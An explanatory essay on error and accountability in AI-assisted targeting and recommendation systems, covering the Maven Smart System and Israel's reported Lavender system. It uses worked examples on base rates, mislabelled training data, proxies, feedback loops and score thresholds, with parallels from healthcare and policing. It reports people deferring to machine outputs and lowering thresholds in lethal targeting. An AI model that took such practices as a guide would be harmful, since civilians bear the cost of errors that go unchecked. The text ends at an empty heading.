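# Errors and accountability in AI-assisted targeting and recommendation systems

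## How AI-assisted targeting works and how its errors are counted

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives recommendations to a human who formally decides what to do. In military targeting, a recommendation names an object, a place or a person as a possible target, and an officer may accept or refuse it. Armed forces have used computers in this role for decades, for example to detect aircraft or to work out how far a plane can fly on its remaining fuel. Engineers wrote the rules for those older systems, and the same input always gave the same output. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), the newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. Such a system can give a wrong recommendation even when there is no faulty rule for an engineer to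 find and correct.

The running example here is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for finding and striking targets. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. Palantir is the main supplier (the firm that builds or sells the system) and the US military is the deployer (the body that uses it). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers roughly 80,000 in 2026. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, it helped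 American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what had been possible before.

### From data to a strike

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in which a program scanned satellite images and marked a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers looked at the images and confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The present system follows the same sequence with more data and more intermediate steps.

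The data come from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Maven puts the data on a single map, together with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Computer-vision models then search the images. These models learn from examples that each have a label, which is the answer the model should reproduce, such as "tank" or "truck". A model typically gives each object it detects a score, and the system reports those that score above a threshold. Maven shows each reported object inside a yellow box.

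A detection becomes a target only when somebody nominates it for attack. In a March 2026 demonstration, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, moved a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click", as quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. Some systems elsewhere nominate people instead of objects by comparing their recorded behaviour with that of suspected fighters, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. A reviewer can often tell from a photograph whether an object is a tank, but membership of an armed group is not visible in the same way.

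The system then ranks the targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in place. The only available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system revises its estimate of civilian harm, and the officers and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. Maven also ranks aircraft and weapons, using factors that include time to strike, distance and fuel. It has also used large language models, including Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book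 on Maven, explains in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that these models speed up the surrounding work but do not find the targets in the images.

Several reviewers check Maven's recommendations before anyone acts on them. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024), an official account of one brigade's work, describes how the software filters the data, an intelligence analyst examines what remains, and operations staff validate it against the commander's objective. Confirmed targets pass to the artillery's own command software, which generates the orders to fire. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. After the strike, users watch its effects through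 the same sensors and store their damage assessment in the same platform.

Civilian systems follow much the same steps. In a police face search, software compares a face from a camera image with a database of photographs and lists the closest matches, and an investigator decides whether to pursue one. In benefit checks, software scores claims by how likely they are to involve error or fraud and passes the high-scoring claims to a caseworker. In medical imaging, software marks a suspicious area on a scan, and a doctor decides whether to order further tests.

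Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) draw this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, but acknowledge that it can blur. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without an operator's decision. Pentagon policy still relies on the distinction, since Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out.

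### Where errors enter, and who controls each step

An error can enter at any of six steps, and a different group of people usually controls each one.

| Step | Example of an error | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and training | Annotators label farm trucks as launchers, or the training images contain no snow | The supplier, and the agency that collects and labels the images |
| Threshold | A low setting fills the screen with harmless objects | The supplier sets a default, which the deployer may change |
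| Current records | A file still lists a building under its former use | The deployer's intelligence staff |
| Display | A marker covers the detail that would reveal the mistake | The supplier's designers, on the deployer's instructions |
| Human review | A hurried analyst confirms a wrong label | The reviewer, and the commanders who set staffing and pace |
| Action | Civilians arrive after approval and nobody checks again | The authorising commander and the unit that fires |

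In practice the division is messier. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the software licences and managed the text functions. An order of March 2026 moved all oversight of the Maven Smart System to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counts at least 21 private companies that took part in development and reports that another contractor, ECS Federal, brought them in and dropped them as needed. A soldier who sees a wrong box on the screen may not know which of these organisations could fix it. In one exercise, however, soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed had direct contact with the developers, who improved it quickly.

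Designers' choices about the display, made months before a reviewer uses it, have some influence over what the reviewer can catch. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms in Somalia assessed drone video one still at a time, so their markers flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The team then had to choose between an open box and a solid blob as the marker. A blob could hide whatever a person was carrying on the shoulder, whether or not it was a weapon.

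Individual reviewers also have less control than they seem to, because others set the pace of the decisions they answer for. According to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, the military's own decision cycle had humans at six points, and computers were replacing them at three. The commander still made the final decision to strike. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a team of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

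### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are rocket launchers and the rest are civilian trucks. Software examines all of them and marks those it classifies as launchers.

| | Launchers | Trucks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not marked | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a person, place or case that the system wrongly picks out, and a false negative is one that it wrongly passes over. There are 495 false positives and 10 false negatives here. Precision is the share of the system's picks that are correct, which is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group sought, here 1%.

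This software finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks only 5% of the trucks, which sounds respectable. Yet about 85% of its marks are wrong, because there are so many more trucks to be wrong about. In general,

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of true targets that the software finds, and f the share of everything else that it wrongly marks. If launchers made up half of the vehicles, the same software would have a precision of about 95%. A supplier could therefore report an excellent result from a test set full of launchers, and the deployer could see most of the marks turn out wrong on an ordinary road, without anyone having misreported anything.

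A high accuracy figure can also be misleading. The software in the table correctly classifies about 95% of all vehicles, but a program that marked nothing would correctly classify about 99%. According to Military Times, Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system has since improved dramatically. The 2024 figures also don't separate false positives, which can endanger civilians, from false negatives, which can endanger soldiers under fire. A system's confidence in its own results can be misleading too. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions.

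Human review changes the count again. If reviewers rejected 80% of the wrongly marked trucks and, by mistake, 10% of the correctly marked launchers, they would pass on 99 trucks and 81 launchers. Precision would rise to 45%, but the number of missed launchers would also rise, from 10 to 19. A fair count of errors has to cover the software and the people together, since their joint output leads to a strike.

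### Two rival claims

Supporters of these systems argue that machines remove errors that people make when they are tired, overloaded or missing information. Manson cites a case in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot, and CSIS notes that nobody reviewed some of the footage from Iraq and Afghanistan. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Probasco describes the manual firing process as inefficient and open to error from data collection to final permission. In Somalia, an algorithm eventually picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Stanley has called the traditional way "the most risky course of action". According to the summary of TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), Palantir now promotes its products with a focus on civilian protection.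 The 2024 comparison favoured human analysts, but its results imply that they still got about one object in six wrong.

Critics reply that the machines move human error to earlier and less visible steps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a decision-support system structures the choice before the human considers it. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that people make some targeting decisions, such as what type of object counts as a target, during design and development, long before any particular attack. Outdated intelligence can also introduce an error before the attack, as it apparently did in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The final reviewer may then confirm the result out of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Speed adds to the problem. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson's work, reports that language models raised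 Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them is eroding.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim. If Barakat's account is right, the software corrected a human oversight and the result was still a false positive. In that case, the mistake was inferring that the people in the vehicle were hostile, and better object detection would not have prevented it.

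The two claims are not strict opposites, and both could be partly true. They do make different predictions, though. If the first is right, teams with the system should make fewer errors in total than teams without it. If the second is right, reviewers' own slips may become rarer while errors from training, thresholds and old records take their place, with little or no fall in the total. To test this, a researcher would need:

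- a measured error rate for people who work without the system, on the same cases and with the same time
- the same measurement for people who work with it, with false positives and false negatives counted separately
- a later check of what each target really was, and a record that traces each error to the step where it began
- the number of decisions as well as the rate, since a force that halves its error rate from 10% to 5% and goes from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 makes 50 errors a day where it used to make 10.

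The baseline would also include machine errors. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device ran out of battery and restarted with its own location in place of the enemy's, so the missile hit the American team using it.

Little of this evidence is public. The best-known measure of Maven's benefit is that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That comparison shows a gain in efficiency but gives no error rate for either group. Shabibi finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that they reduced it. The rise alone does not prove that the software caused the harm, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed. The Pentagon also keeps secret how many strikes in Iraq and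 Syria the algorithms assisted. The military may not always collect the data for itself either. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

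## Errors in labels, training data and assumptions

People label the images used to train and test a computer-vision model. Developers usually keep some of the labelled images out of training, run the trained model on them and report how often its answers match the labels. Published accuracy therefore measures agreement with the labellers, and if they made mistakes, it can be a poor guide to how often the model is right.

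The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to compare vision models. Each test image has one of 1,000 labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The original label typically reflected the search query used to find the picture, which often did not match the main object in it. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, but others take an expert to identify. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a layperson, and the team confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

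Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label images. They were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2024) later invited bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, part of it for Maven. Targeting needs finer labels than most intelligence work. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the agency, explains in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Such labels are hard to get, and they go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

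### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose that there are two possible answers, launcher or truck. The model is truly right a fraction a of the time, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, with no connection to the model's own mistakes. The model's answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a model is 95% accurate and the share of wrong labels, e, is 10%, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The model looks nine points worse than it is, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. Differences between models also shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a true lead of 2 points would appear as 1.6. A developer who knew e could calculate the true accuracy, but usually has only a rough estimate of e. If e were between 8% and 12%, a model measured at 86% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about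 93% to 97%.

Consistent errors are more dangerous, because they can make a model look better than it is. For example, annotators might mark 1,000 vehicles in the test images as launchers when 100 of them are crane trucks, because the labelling guide described a launcher as a long vehicle with a raised arm. If the training images contain the same mistake, a model that copies it would match every label and score 100%, even though a tenth of the vehicles it identifies as launchers are cranes. A better model that rejected the cranes would appear to miss 100 launchers, so a developer who compared the two scores would choose the worse model.

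There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) summarises a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. They found that larger models tended to reproduce the systematic errors in their training labels. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the full ImageNet test set. But when the share of originally mislabelled images, with their labels corrected, rose by 6 percentage points, a small model overtook a larger one from the same family.

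The newer relabelling of ImageNet gave a similar result. Volkov and colleagues report that accuracy under their labels rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained models and by 5–6% for language models that can read images. One plausible reason is that the conventional models had learned patterns in ImageNet's original labels, which inflated their scores under those labels. But the new scoring is also more lenient, since it accepts any of several correct labels for an image, and it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

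### Disagreement among labellers

The formula above treats e as a single number, but people who check the same labels can get different values for it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two human relabellings of ImageNet's test images. The share of labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other. The two agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of the images. For each of the remaining 14%, one of them must be mistaken, so their average error rate is at least 7%. It could be higher, because they may also share mistakes.

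Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The ImageNet annotators had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and they revised their guidelines repeatedly to settle such questions. A military labeller has to decide whether a tank with its turret blown off is still a tank, and the answer affects any analyst who later uses the model to assess damage. Judgements about people seem to be harder still. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) audited a dataset of tweets labelled by the writer's stance on a topic and found that 31.7% of the labels were wrong, including 43.9% of those for tweets about feminism. Those figures depend on the auditors' own guidelines, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. There is the same uncertainty about who counted as a fighter in the examples from which Israel's Lavender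 system reportedly learned.

A common remedy for labelling errors is to ask several people and take the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes but, as Volkov and colleagues point out, does not remove a bias that the labellers share. Labelling software can introduce such a bias by suggesting answers. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) collected at least 11 opinions on each object in four datasets and tested the effect of showing labellers a suggested answer. The suggestion raised the share of people choosing that answer by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in one dataset, but had no such effect for street scenes in another. Many labelling teams now use a model's predictions as suggestions, so an older model's mistakes could pass into the labels for its successor, especially where the images are ambiguous.

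Labellers also overlook objects, which was by far the most common fault in all four datasets. In KITTI, a set of street scenes for driverless-car research, the new labels contain 60% more objects than the old ones. If a detector correctly finds a van that nobody labelled, the test counts it as a false positive. With the new labels, one general-purpose detector's score on KITTI rose from 29.2 to 39.4, while the score of a detector trained on the old labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Most of the missing objects were small or uncertain, and some lay in areas that KITTI's original labellers had deliberately ignored. Under a stricter definition that excludes small and uncertain objects, Penquitt and colleagues count missing labels equal to only 2.4% of the original total.

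Small objects matter much more in satellite and drone images than in street scenes. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as head of NGA, compared Maven's task with a face check at an airport. He said the traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view, while the objects his agency looks for fill a tiny fraction of the image.

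### Proxies

Even perfectly accurate labels can record the wrong thing if developers use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.

The best-known example is commercial software that US hospitals and insurers used to find patients who would benefit from extra care. The software ranked patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues checked one widely used product against direct signs of illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share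 of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study covered 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, and industry estimates suggested that similar tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Testing the software against actual spending could not have revealed the problem, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked patients in the same unfair way. The researchers found it only because they had separate data on patients' health.

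Predicting something closer to illness was a fairly simple repair in principle. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate, and notes their warning that one product at one hospital may not represent the rest. Yet the practice of predicting cost has survived. An article from HIT Consultant (2026), a health-technology outlet, recommends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity", and HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, has published a similar recommendation. Cost does correlate with severity, and insurers already have the data. The objection is that the correlation can differ between groups, and an average over all patients will hide the difference.

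Proxies have also failed in other fields. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated what people had earned each fortnight by averaging their income over a year. In targeting, a system might use a person's contacts as a proxy for membership of an armed group. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), a post on the Red Cross's law blog, describes a hypothetical system that links people to an enemy commander because they went to the same school or have an acquaintance in common. Even if accurately recorded, such a link is almost no evidence that the person is a fighter.

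### Missing outcomes and feedback

Agencies often learn the truth only about the cases they chose to examine. Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 claims and investigates 1,000 of them, which its staff selected because the claimants had irregular earnings. The staff find errors in 100. If 5% of the 9,000 claims that nobody examined also contain errors, the agency has missed 450 incorrect claims, more than four times as many as it found.

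A developer who trains a model on these records could treat the unexamined claims as correct, but that adds 450 wrong labels, all of them among people whom the staff did not suspect. The model will then learn to flag the same kinds of people the staff suspected, and if it does flag one of the 450, that will register as a false positive in testing. Leaving out the unexamined claims avoids the wrong labels, but the model then has no examples of claimants with regular earnings. A better solution is to investigate a random sample of the unexamined claims. A sample of 500 would turn up about 25 errors and put the error rate at 5%, give or take roughly 2 points, but many claimants who did nothing wrong would have to go through an investigation.

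The corresponding gap in military records is harder to fill. If a force decides not to strike an object, it has little reason to find out what the object was, and after a strike, the evidence may be destroyed. The force's own assessment then becomes the recorded outcome. If the survivor's account of the 2019 strike in Syria is true and the military's assessment became a training label, a later model would learn from a vehicle wrongly labeled as hostile.

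Feedback occurs when a system's recommendations affect the data that later train or update it. Predictive policing is the standard example. Suppose two districts, north and south, have the same amount of crime, and each of ten police patrols records two offences a week wherever it goes. If six patrols happen to start in the north and four in the south, the first week's records will show 12 offences in the north and 8 in the south.

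If software then allocates patrols in proportion to recorded offences, it sends six north and four south again. The records show 12 and 8 again the next week and every week after that, and after a year the police have a large file that appears to show 50% more crime in the north. If the software instead sends eight patrols to whichever district has more recorded offences, the second week's figures are 16 and 4, and the north appears to have four times as much crime. The patrols recorded real offences, so each entry may be correct, but it is an error to treat the number of entries as a measure of crime.

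In this simple case, an analyst could correct the error by dividing offences by patrols, which gives two per patrol in both districts. Correcting real data is harder because patrols may behave differently in different places. Reports from victims depend less on where the police go, but people in some areas are more willing to call the police than people in others. A similar loop could arise in military surveillance if commanders sent drones mainly to places where earlier drones had found targets.

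### When conditions change

Training adjusts a model until its answers fit the labelled images, and the model can use any feature that helps. If every tank in the training images stands on pale sand, the model may rely on the sand. Testing it on more images from the same desert will not expose the problem.

Other test sets have similar weaknesses. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for classifying scanned documents, found that about 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model could classify them correctly from memory. All the documents also came from one industry and one era. According to the audit, a high score on the benchmark is no evidence of how well a model would classify documents from other industries or eras.

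The overconfident Air Force program from 2021 failed after a change of this kind. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Its accuracy collapsed on data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data. The program's confidence scores did not reveal the failure, presumably because they came from the same training as its answers. Driverless car developers can respond to such failures by filming more streets, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are much harder to get. Some developers make up for the shortage with artificial images, though Viveros Álvarez warns that these are often inaccurate.

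Maven also performed worse outside the desert. Manson told The Wire China that its accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks properly or pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

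Changed conditions also affect predictions about people. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* discusses SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. Its developers calibrated it to average risk in four European regions. Studies in the Netherlands found that it worked less well for poorer patients and people of non-Dutch origin, whose risks a regional average reflects poorly.

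Older rule-based systems have no training images to mislabel, but they can also fail when their designers' assumptions do not hold. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its American crew fired, killing both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry found several causes, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the lack of an identification signal from the Tornado. Classification rules that rely on friendly aircraft identifying themselves can become deadly when one does not.

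### Maven's measured accuracy

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few and do not all measure the same thing. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a figure of about 80% for identifying people, vehicles and types of building one week into the first combat trials, which began around the end of 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. These could both be true because, as in the launcher example, a system can find most of the objects it should and still be wrong about most of what it marks.

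The most quoted comparison, from 2024, is roughly 60% accuracy for Maven against 84% for human analysts. Military Times credits the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that they came from tests and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, which had been trying out Maven for targeting since 2020. Military Times gives no figure for analysts in the bad weather that more than halved Maven's accuracy, though they would probably have done worse too. Members of the Maven team told Manson that such comparisons are unfair, because the algorithms can search far more territory than any group of analysts and pass on what they find for humans to check. For a long time the team had no measured baseline for humans.

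More recent statements are favourable but less specific. In May 2025, Defense One (2025) quoted Whitworth as saying that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%, which is a measure of speed rather than accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detections as highly accurate, and CSIS reports a dramatic improvement since the 2024 figures. However, Manson said in 2026 that accuracy in recognising ships was still below what anyone would want, despite a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. There appears to be no newer public comparison with human analysts on the same images. The 60% figure is therefore best read as a measurement of older models, not as an estimate of what Maven can do now.

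### Are shared errors easier to fix?

Many recommendations depend on one model, so one repair can improve all the later ones. Manson recalled in her interview with Bateman that when Maven performed poorly in Ukraine, the team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, in some cases overnight. Detection scores recovered, although this took time. A commander who wanted the same improvement from a hundred analysts would have to retrain each of them, and some would forget what they had learned. Developers can also run a corrected model over old cases to see which recommendations change.

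Models can help people find bad labels. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and looked at the 1,892 test images that all of them got wrong. Of the images the annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall, so checking the images that every model gets wrong is an efficient way to find wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues describe another test, in which annotators revisited difficult images on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About half the time, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

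The argument against a shared model is that its errors repeat wherever it runs, and the usual safeguards may not catch them. If two analysts each misjudge 10% of vehicles independently, they will both misjudge the same vehicle only 1% of the time, so a second opinion is valuable. Two headquarters that use the same model will make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds no evidence that they are right. Hospitals had a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians had not recognised this because they see one patient's alert at a time.

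The search for bad labels has limits too. By my calculation from Guo's figures, the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. For the rest, at least one classifier predicted the same wrong label, and these include the errors that models have learned to reproduce. Penquitt and colleagues tested automatic methods for finding real label errors in object detection. On one large dataset, the best method found about half of the errors, and more than 60% of its alerts were false. Methods that had done well on artificial errors did much worse on real ones.

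Errors can persist after they are found. Most researchers still use ImageNet's labels from 2012, despite years of published corrections, and the errors have spread to other test sets built on them. Pierson notes that military secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and that approval procedures can prevent changes to a model. Newer models that learn from broad collections of data need fewer hand-made labels, which may ease the problem, but someone still has to check whether their output is correct.

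Shared errors can be harder to find than scattered human ones, but once found they are probably easier to correct. How hard they are to find depends a great deal on whether there is a reliable source of truth outside the system. The Maven team had one in Ukraine, because the tanks were in plain view and nobody doubted what they were. Developers of a model that picks out suspected members of an armed group would need equally certain examples, and they may have no way to get them.

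## Score thresholds and the people wrongly picked out

Someone has to choose the score above which the system reports a person or object, because the trained model does not determine it. That choice sets how many false positives to accept for each additional correct identification, and false positives harm different people than missed targets do. If an army sets the threshold too high, it misses fighters who can then attack its soldiers. A threshold that is too low leads the army to wrongly pick out more people who have done nothing and have no say in where it is set.

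The precision formula from the launcher example makes the exchange visible. With new letters, it reads

precision = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

where p is the base rate, S is the share of true members that the system finds, and F is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 30,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 belong to an armed group, so p is 3%. An officer can choose between two thresholds.

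| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of members found (S) | 90% | 95% |
| Share of others wrongly flagged (F) | 1% | 3% |
| Members flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Members missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Precision | 74% | 49% |

Lowering the threshold finds 1,500 more members and wrongly flags 19,400 more people, or about 13 for each extra member. Only 7% of the added names are correct, which is not apparent from the overall precision of 49%. This pattern is normal because, if the scores carry any information, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be members than those above it. Each further reduction therefore tends to find fewer members and wrongly flag more people for each one found.

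The officer can also compare the harm of missing a member, M, with the harm of wrongly flagging someone, W. Flagging a person makes sense only when the probability that they are a member exceeds W / (W + M). For the lower threshold to be worthwhile, missing one member would have to be at least 13 times as bad as wrongly flagging one other person. A benefits agency might accept that ratio if a flag leads only to a letter asking for payslips, but it is much harder to defend if a flag leads to an air strike. The rule also requires a probability, and a score of 80 out of 100 does not necessarily mean that 80% of the people with that score are members.

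### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case in which officers reportedly moved a threshold during a war. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in Gaza. They said the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A high enough rating made someone a potential target for assassination.

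The model learned from records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for people who resembled them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, though many civilians also change phones during a war. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data also included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, a labelling choice that made the system more likely to pick out people who communicate like civilians.

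In a February 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that Human Rights Watch (2024) believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers train a model on a list of known members and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the training data include no confirmed non-members, developers cannot calculate F from them. Only an investigation can show whether a flagged person is a previously unknown fighter or was flagged by mistake.

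In the same talk, the officer said his unit would "rank the results and determine the threshold". According to Abraham, the threshold varied. A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure to produce more. At its peak the system produced 37,000 potential human targets, but B. said the number changed all the time because it depended on how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army defined the term more broadly, the system began to return civil defence personnel and police officers.

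B.'s account mixes two decisions. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known fighters less. Broadening the definition changes who counts as a correct answer, so a police officer who would have been a false positive becomes a true positive, although he is no more dangerous than before. The broader definition could even raise measured precision. If the list runs out at one threshold, the remaining names are those with lower scores, so a shortage of targets is a poor reason to lower the threshold.

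About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of the names correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. The sources told Abraham that from then on, nobody required them to examine the evidence behind a name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each one, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a man who had been listed by mistake.

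The sources said the army usually struck suspects on the list at home, and two of them said officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior operative. A strike on someone wrongly listed could therefore kill a whole family with no fighter among them.

Some officers defended the method. B. said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior suspect, so an army must accept the margin of error. These are serious arguments, but B.'s comparison needs an error rate for the grieving soldier as well as for the machine, and he gave none. The other officer treated the margin of error as fixed, but officers were changing it by moving the threshold.

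### The denial and the later reporting

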